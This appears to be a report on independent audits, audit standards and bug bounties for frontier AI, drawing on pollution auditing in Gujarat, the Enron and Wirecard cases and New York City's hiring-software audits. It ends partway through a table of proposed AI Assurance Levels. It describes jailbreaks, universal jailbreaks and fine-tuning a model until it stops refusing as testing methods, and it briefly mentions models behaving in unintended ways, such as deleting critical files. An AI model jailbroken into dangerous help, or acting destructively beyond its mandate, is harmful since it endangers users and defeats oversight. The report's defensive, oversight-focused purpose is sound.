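# Commercial audit standards and bug bounties for frontier AI risk

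## What audits, audit standards and bug bounties are

In an audit, an independent party checks an organisation's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a defined kind of flaw under set rules. Accountants have long audited company finances, and software companies have long paid bounties for security holes. In the 2020s researchers, developers and lawmakers began trying to apply both to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time.

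Frontier developers still do most of the safety checks on their own systems. They choose the tests, run them and publish a summary, usually in a "system card" that describes a model's properties and risks. In a keynote recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

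### Why public documents are not enough

A reader of a system card usually cannot tell the exact conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to real use, or whether someone softened or left out a bad result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that more disclosure would help but cannot solve the problem completely. Some details should stay secret because they are dangerous. For example, a full account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon would also help a person trying to build one. Other details are trade secrets, and much of the rest means little without an expert to interpret it.

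Incentives are another problem, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it early. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a review or sign off on it before it is finished, and even honest staff can persuade themselves that their doubts are unfounded.

Developers argue for outside assessment more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal work that may add expertise and confidence "in appropriate contexts". On this view, the company still decides when it needs an outside assessment.

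The risks at issue are ones that a company can cause or prevent by its own conduct:

- People may misuse a model, for instance to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.
- A model may behave in ways that neither its developer nor its users intended, such as permanently deleting critical files.
- Thieves may copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have already lost AI research secrets to theft.
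- A company's own staff may use a model before its release, or one that it never releases, with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than customers get. Nobody could discover this by testing the public product.

Lawmakers call a risk catastrophic when the harm could reach mass casualties or very large damage, though each law sets its own threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine harms such as emotional dependence on AI systems, which two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave out.

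### Evaluations, audits, certificates and inspections

People use the terms for outside checks loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. To see how these practices differ, suppose a developer states that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon.

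An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator, who may well work for the developer, asks the model several hundred dangerous questions and counts how many it answers. This measurement is less stable than it looks. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs by chance. A system that passed last month may also behave differently after an update. For both reasons, evaluators have to repeat their tests.

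An auditor of the same claim has more to check, namely whether the company ran the evaluation as described, whether the tested model is the one customers use, and whether managers followed their own rule about what to do with a bad score. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in a definition reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far the subject meets the requirements that apply, called the "audit criteria". Auditors may not audit work they are responsible for, but a company's own staff may audit another department (a first-party audit) and a customer may audit a supplier (a second-party audit). In the debate about frontier AI, "audit" normally means a third-party audit, by an outside body. Brundage and colleagues reject internal audit departments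 as too dependent on the company to give credible assurance.

After an audit, a certification body can issue a certificate declaring that the company, or one of its products or management systems, conforms to a named standard. Certificates are attractive because customers can read them quickly. But a certificate describes what the auditor saw, and AI developers constantly change their models, filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version and safety settings it is based on, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when the company changes them materially.

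Government inspectors have legal authority to demand records that a company would rather keep private, and they can start penalty proceedings. A private auditor has whatever access a contract or an audit law provides. Governments also run tests without using such powers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers, and this report calls that work evaluation.

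### Three things that people call a standard

Some standards define safe practice for the developer, such as how a company must guard its weights or which tests a model must pass before release. Auditors use these rules as the audit criteria. The rules can come from law, industry practice or the company's own frontier AI framework, a published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. This is a serious gap, because an audit is only as demanding as its criteria. If a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", the public learns almost nothing from an auditor confirming it.

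Other standards set rules for the audit itself, covering what evidence to collect, by what method, and how to report. Accountants have a general one in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for work other than checking historical financial information. It distinguishes two levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence a conclusion deserves. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Brundage and colleagues build on this idea in their four AI Assurance Levels. ISAE 3000 isn't specific to any subject, so an auditor could follow it fully without knowing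 what a safe AI developer does.

The third group of rules covers the auditor's competence and independence. ISAE 3000 largely takes these for granted, since it assumes a practitioner bound by a professional code of ethics and a firm with its own quality control. AI auditing does not yet have such a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and sets out the case for making it a profession. Governments have begun to give guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has issued a best-practice document on third-party evaluators.

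A single document can mix these kinds of rule. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations recommended by a group of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, has rules for both the audit (sufficient technical access) and the auditor (disclosure of financial ties). Established fields divide the material more finely. ISO (2025), a draft of the auditing guide ISO 19011, concentrates on internal audits and audits of suppliers, and leaves the requirements for third-party certification of management systems to another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. A company's statement that an auditor has checked it "to a standard" therefore doesn't make clear which kind of standard was used.

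### Who takes part, and who pays

An assurance engagement involves three parties, according to *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). A practitioner gives the conclusion. A responsible party, here the AI developer, is accountable for the information being examined. Intended users rely on the report, and at least one of them must not be the responsible party.

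For a frontier developer, the users might be business customers, insurers, investors, regulators or the public. Practitioners need not know every user by name, but ICAEW's *Three-party relationship* advises them to accept the work only if they can identify a typical user, because otherwise they may be unable to tell which criteria are suitable. An insurer pricing a policy would choose different criteria from a citizen worried about pandemics. Not all users can see the full report, because it may contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

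The IAASB also defines an "engaging party", whoever hires the practitioner. When the audited company is the engaging party, it pays the person who judges it. Setting a fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. The auditor may still hope for next year's contract, and an AI evaluator may also fear losing access to the next model. ICAEW notes that users sometimes do the hiring instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum. This would make assessors less dependent on any one company, although the industry as a whole would still be paying them.

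### What an auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three terms from software testing. The biological-weapons claim shows how they differ.

With black-box access, the auditor can send the model questions and read its answers. If it refuses every time, she learns only that it refused those questions in that wording. With gray-box access, she also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may find that a refusal was only slightly more likely than a harmful answer. With white-box access, she has the whole model, including its weights. She can fine-tune it (train it further) until it stops refusing, then test whether it already had the dangerous knowledge.

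An auditor with only black-box access also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum access needed for an informative audit can still be far from enough for a rigorous one.

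Those risks are real. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an outsider who sees output probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. They think companies can probably contain these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures used in other industries.

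They also treat information and time as separate limits. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An auditor may learn less from two days of deep access than from two months of shallow access. Access to documents, source code, training data and the company's internal test results also matters, and Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access.

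Sources define the colour labels slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access can include a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under gray-box access. An audit report is easier to interpret if it lists exactly what the auditor received.

### How a bug bounty works

Bug bounties give someone who has found a security hole a legal and paid alternative to selling it or exposing it in public. With AI models the flaw is often a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on a wide range of such requests. A typical programme runs through seven steps:

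1. Scope: the company names the model and the kind of flaw it will pay for.
2. Rules: it states what testers may do, what they must keep confidential, and whether it offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.
3. Report: a tester submits the flaw with enough detail for the company to reproduce it.
4. Triage: staff check that the flaw is genuine, new and within scope, and grade its severity.
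5. Reward: the company pays according to that grade.
6. Fix: engineers remove the flaw or reduce its effect.
7. Disclosure: the company or the tester publishes the finding, often after a delay that leaves time for the fix.

The later steps are harder to apply to AI, because engineers can often patch a software bug but may have no ready repair for a weakness in a trained model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), the first extended source for much of this discussion, argued that a company might still pay for such a finding because accurate warnings are valuable to users.

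An auditor checks whether a company meets stated criteria, while a bounty organiser invites anyone who qualifies to find a counterexample. One working universal jailbreak refutes the claim that a model has none, regardless of who found it or why. Receiving no reports proves much less, since the reward may have been too small, the scope too narrow or the testers too few. An audit can cover areas that bounty hunters do not reach, such as the protection of weights or the use of unreleased models inside the company, but readers then depend on the auditor's criteria, access and honesty. The methods overlap in practice. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attack systems as well as check requirements, and they describe bounties as an ongoing, market-based extension of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's consent.

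### The 2020 proposal for safety bounties

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* appeared in April 2020 and grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, wrote it with dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and research institutes. Many AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, and Brundage and his co-authors wanted outsiders to be able to check whether companies followed them. One of their ten recommendations was that developers should pilot "bias and safety bounties".

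The report proposed bounties because people with no tie to a developer had little incentive to look for faults in its systems and no formal way to report them. Journalists and civil society groups had exposed biased systems, and consumers had complained on social media. A bounty would pay such people and bring their findings straight to the developer. One co-author, JB Rubinovitz, had already explored bounties for bias. The report extended the idea to safety claims, such as the claim that a system stays reliable when conditions differ from those in its training.

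The same report recommended third-party auditing more tentatively, calling for a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. Brundage and colleagues did not know who would pay for them or whether licensing auditors was feasible in such a varied field. A bounty programme was easier to set up, since a single company could start one. The company would still have to set rates for flaws of different severity, judge submissions, disclose problems in good time and avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work. Computer security had norms, though no consensus, on how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before making it public, and AI had nothing comparable. Brundage and colleagues also warned that even a well-run programme could miss faults that are hard to discover, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance.

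## How audits performed elsewhere: factory pollution, company accounts and hiring software

In most audit markets, including AI, the audited company pays the auditor and usually chooses it too. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this leads auditors to report what the client wants to hear, because they rarely know what an accurate report would have contained. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists found out by repeating auditors' pollution measurements at factories.

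### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The factory hires a private firm, whose staff visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report the readings. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

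Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that auditors were skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly chose about half for the new arrangement in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. Four things changed:

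- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money themselves, so it did not come from the plants.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
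- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how well its readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. The auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors who made up a number seem to have picked one that was legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

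Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. Their honesty depended heavily on the terms of the job, not only on which firms signed up. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both arrangements at once, and comparisons within the same firm also show higher reported pollution under the new terms.

The factories also cut pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

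The reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a bundle, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee without auditing any better if nobody re-checked the work, and re-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose an auditor known to be lenient. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but other things could have changed at the same time. The experiment lasted only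 two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Company accounts, from Enron to Wirecard

Financial auditors in the United States work under much closer supervision than Gujarat's pollution auditors did, largely because of the scandal at Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Enron had kept debts out of its accounts with the help of partnerships run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts for years. Andersen also sold Enron consulting and other services, and earned more from these than from the audit. Its staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned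 the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

Enron provided only a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was an enormous client for the Houston office and the partners who handled the account. An audit firm can therefore look independent in its published finances even when some of its auditors' careers depend on one company.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the law, the audited company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor instead of the managers. The law also restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the same client. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms at fixed intervals, but Congress did not require it.

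The Act's largest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors. It is a private non-profit body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and imposes fines. Its inspectors also review a selection of finished audits to see whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion, and they regularly find some where it did not. These inspections resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, except that PCAOB inspectors mostly judge the auditor's work and do not measure the company's finances again.

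Germany had a public body supervising auditors, but this did not prevent the collapse of the payments company Wirecard. In June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had listed as cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. EY, another of the largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times, which had been publishing doubts about Wirecard for years, reported that EY had for several years failed to ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held the company's money. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had responded to the newspaper's earlier articles by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

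After such failures, people ask why the auditors didn't catch the fraud, and auditors often answer that an audit was never a guarantee. Much of the public takes a clean opinion to mean that the company is honest and sound, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Accountants call this difference the "expectation gap". According to auditing standards, forged documents and collusion can defeat even a properly conducted audit. The defence has limits, though. EY was criticised for falling short of what auditors themselves promise, because confirming a bank balance with the bank is an elementary step.

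The gap could be wider for frontier AI. Someone who reads that an auditor examined a model will probably conclude that it is safe, even if the auditor only confirmed that the company followed its own procedures.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

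The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios". Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants. The women's selection rate (45%) divided by the men's (60%) gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department does not approve auditors. Anyone can be an auditor if they exercise impartial judgment, have no significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor, and had no part in making or using the tool.

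For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, as a keen job seeker might. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 5% rate for audit reports isn't an estimate for the whole city, because the list consisted largely of companies that recruit Cornell students and included some whose audits the researchers already knew about.

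The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use meets the test. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt, or has an audit it hasn't published. The researchers called this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

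The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, probably in part because employers keep bad results private. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A company's lawyers might well advise against posting a ratio below 0.8, because it could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day.

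Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Their larger collection looks less flattering, since 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a single audit usually contains many ratios. More worrying was the quality of the work:

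- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the known applicants, the figure was 28%.
- Some auditors used invented "test data" where real data was scarce, which the law allows. In at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results said little about how the tool treats real people.
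- Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.
- The city's rules compare every group with the one that has the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. In 54% of the audits at least one did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to count when picking the highest.

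One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm in which a tool failed on any point.

Public enforcement should have caught some of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, reported that the city department's first two years of enforcement had been ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had identified one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had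 also made its decisions without consulting the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. That November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which now has more money and staff. The city still knows little about the software's effects. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

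### Who should choose and pay a frontier AI auditor

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so each would make up a large share of an auditor's work. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one plant lost about 7% of its work. An auditor with five frontier developers as equal clients would lose 20% if one left. The case for not letting companies choose their own auditors is therefore stronger in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat.

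Assigning auditors at random would be harder, however. It worked in Gujarat because dozens of certified firms could take the same standard measurements. Far fewer organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons or inspect how a company protects its weights, and choosing among two or three candidates leaves little room for randomness. An outside body could still appoint the auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as they surely would here. If the company could not end the term early or renew it, the auditor would have little to gain from pleasing the company.

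Other industries have tried several ways of paying:

- **The company pays, but independent directors choose the auditor.** Sarbanes-Oxley works this way. The arrangement is easy to copy, but it is only as good as the directors' independence from management.
- **The company pays in advance, whatever the result.** New York's attorney general negotiated such terms with credit rating agencies in 2008. As with any fixed fee, the company can still go elsewhere next time.
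- **The users of the report pay.** Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, in which one agency charged the rated companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. For frontier AI, insurers or large customers could pay. But anyone can read a published report free of charge, so each user would prefer to let the others buy it, and a private report would not help the public.
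- **A common fund pays.** This comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. But there the researchers supplied the money, so the experiment can't tell us how a fund would behave if the audited companies financed it and could press for lower fees or friendlier rules.

Of these, a common fund combined with outside appointment has the best evidence. If developers have to finance the fund, a legally fixed contribution would give them less influence than a voluntary one. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives but do not settle on a model. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

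Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors' concern for their reputation can matter more in concentrated markets, but say recent American history shows it isn't enough to keep them honest without regulatory oversight. Andersen had one of the best-known names in accounting, yet it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

### Checking the auditor without a settled measurement

Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Such a body could immediately check, for example, whether an auditor ran the tests it reported, saw the documents it cites and disclosed its financial ties.

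Re-checking the results themselves is harder. In Gujarat the engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and half their visits took place within ten days. An AI developer can change a model or its filters in that time. A second tester would need a preserved copy of the exact version the auditor examined, along with its settings, to repeat the test and see whether the score is similar.

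She could not show in this way that the test was good. Everyone in Gujarat agreed on what a milligram of dust was and how much the law allowed, but nobody has an equivalent unit for how much a model increases the risk of a pandemic. Two auditors could agree on a score that has little to do with the danger, so it would be premature to copy the accuracy bonus for anything except narrow, repeatable tests. New York's experience is discouraging, since its auditors had a simple prescribed formula and still produced results that readers could not compare.

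The small number of clients also makes bad audits harder to detect. The researchers in Gujarat could tell that something was wrong because hundreds of readings clustered just below the limit. Five or ten audits a year, each using different tests, would not reveal such a pattern, so an overseer of frontier AI auditors would have to examine individual audits closely. That requires staff about as skilled as the auditors. The New York City department's reviewers missed problems in much simpler documents.

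### Closing the ways out

Companies can also escape an audit by deciding that they don't need one, as happened in both Gujarat and New York. Around 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming they were not eligible, and the reform did not change that. The dirtiest plants under the old arrangement seem to have been especially likely not to file.

This problem should be easier to solve for frontier AI. The leading developers are few and well known, so a regulator could publish a list of those that need an audit, and people would notice a missing report. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place and keep the old versions. Doing this for the few frontier developers would cost very little.

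A developer on the list could still narrow what the auditor looks at. It might leave out a model that only its own staff use, or classify a major change as a routine update, much as a New York employer can decide that its software merely assists a human. The rules would have to define the audit's scope in terms the auditor can verify, and let her report anything the company withheld.

Developers would also fear creating evidence against themselves, as the New York employers did, and they would have much more money at stake. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body had offered employers legal protection for publishing an honest audit. Such protection would encourage candour, but it could leave injured people without a remedy. A less drastic option is for the auditor to send the full report directly to the regulator, so that the company cannot suppress a bad result.

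The regulator must then be willing to act on what it receives. Gujarat's worst polluters cut their pollution when accurate readings put them at risk of closure, while an employer in New York can publish a very low impact ratio and still comply fully with Local Law 144.

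## The AI Assurance Levels proposal and what an audit standard must specify

New York's hiring law gave auditors a formula but no pass mark, and it let employers decide whether they needed an audit. A standard for frontier AI would have to specify much more, because the auditor must judge secret systems and internal decisions as well as numbers. The most detailed proposal so far is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published in January 2026. It defines an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

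The proposal is mainly about models whose weights stay with the developer. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without its safeguards, so an audit of those safeguards provides much less assurance.

### AVERI, the institute behind the proposal

The paper appeared alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that Brundage co-founded in 2025 after seven years at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that by the launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI is a think tank and does not want to become an audit firm. He expects accounting firms, testing companies and startups to do most of the auditing. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute still plans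 some pilot audits to show that the idea can work.

No single donor provides most of AVERI's money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it API credits for their models. AVERI accepts such credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Brundage. The policy doesn't extend to individuals, and current and former employees of frontier developers have donated, though no current executives have. Two of the other funders have their own reasons to want more audits. The AI Underwriting Company sells AI insurance and writes a standard for AI products, and Fathom campaigns for government-licensed verifiers.

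Brundage calls the paper a vision rather than a finished standard. He describes AEF-1, the short standard that AVERI staff helped to write for the AI Evaluator Forum, as an early "bronze standard". A "gold standard" would need practical details, such as when a company should tell auditors how it trained a model, and whether the auditors should use company laptops for that work.

### What a standard has to specify

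An auditor who wanted to follow the proposal would need a rule on each of eight points. Brundage and colleagues cover some of them thoroughly and others only in outline:

- Risks: they name misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and harms that arise from people's relationships with AI systems. They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered all of them except those that involved no frontier AI or did no very significant harm. They leave out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills.
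- Unit audited: the whole company, including systems it never releases.
- Audit criteria: the company's own policies, the law and good industry practice. They set no pass marks.
- Access: deep enough to convince a sceptic, through channels secure enough for the company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold that against it.
- Methods: the auditor chooses the tests and should write down in advance what result would count as a failure. She keeps enough records for someone else to repeat her work. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and she records its objections.
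- Independence: a lead auditor may not own shares in the audited company, while specialists who own some may help if they disclose it. Financial auditors often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as the most that should come from one client. With so few frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher.
- Report: the scope, anything left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommended repairs.
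- Validity: the conditions under which the conclusion holds, and the changes that end it.

Evaluation organisations have since set out their own terms on some of these points in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with frontier developers. They also want each developer to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Brundage and colleagues require more than one auditor only at their two highest assurance levels.

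### Why audit the company and not just a model

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's main chatbot and correctly finds that its safeguards work. A reader could still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer's public chatbot may be its best-behaved system. The developer usually has many others, including research versions, previews for partners, models adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the chatbot.

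The chatbot may change after the test even if its weights stay the same. Engineers can relax a filter, connect it to a new tool or send some users to a different model. Each is a small change for the engineers but may make misuse much easier.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may answer it in harmless-looking pieces over several, or carry out a long, harmful automated task in which no single step looks suspicious. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. An auditor who tests each component separately could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

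The fourth error concerns theft. A company may protect its public product with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store the model's weights on poorly defended servers. A thief who copied the weights would not have to get past the chatbot's filters.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Training a large model uses many chips for a long time, so a full record of what a company's chips were doing, known as compute accounting, can reveal an undisclosed model. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps auditors decide how far to trust it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

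But a wider audit is harder to do well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, warned that results become more variable as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several systems working together. Much of the evidence in a company audit would come from records and interviews rather than tests, but someone would still have to combine test scores, a security review and interviews into one judgment about the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this needs more research, and suggest borrowing from the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

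### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues treat their first two AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, as roughly equivalent to accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, and add two higher levels. An auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness at the lower levels, and at the higher levels she also tries to rule out deliberate deception by the company. Each row of the table adds to the access granted in the rows above it.

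| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with chain of thought and output probabilities; filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
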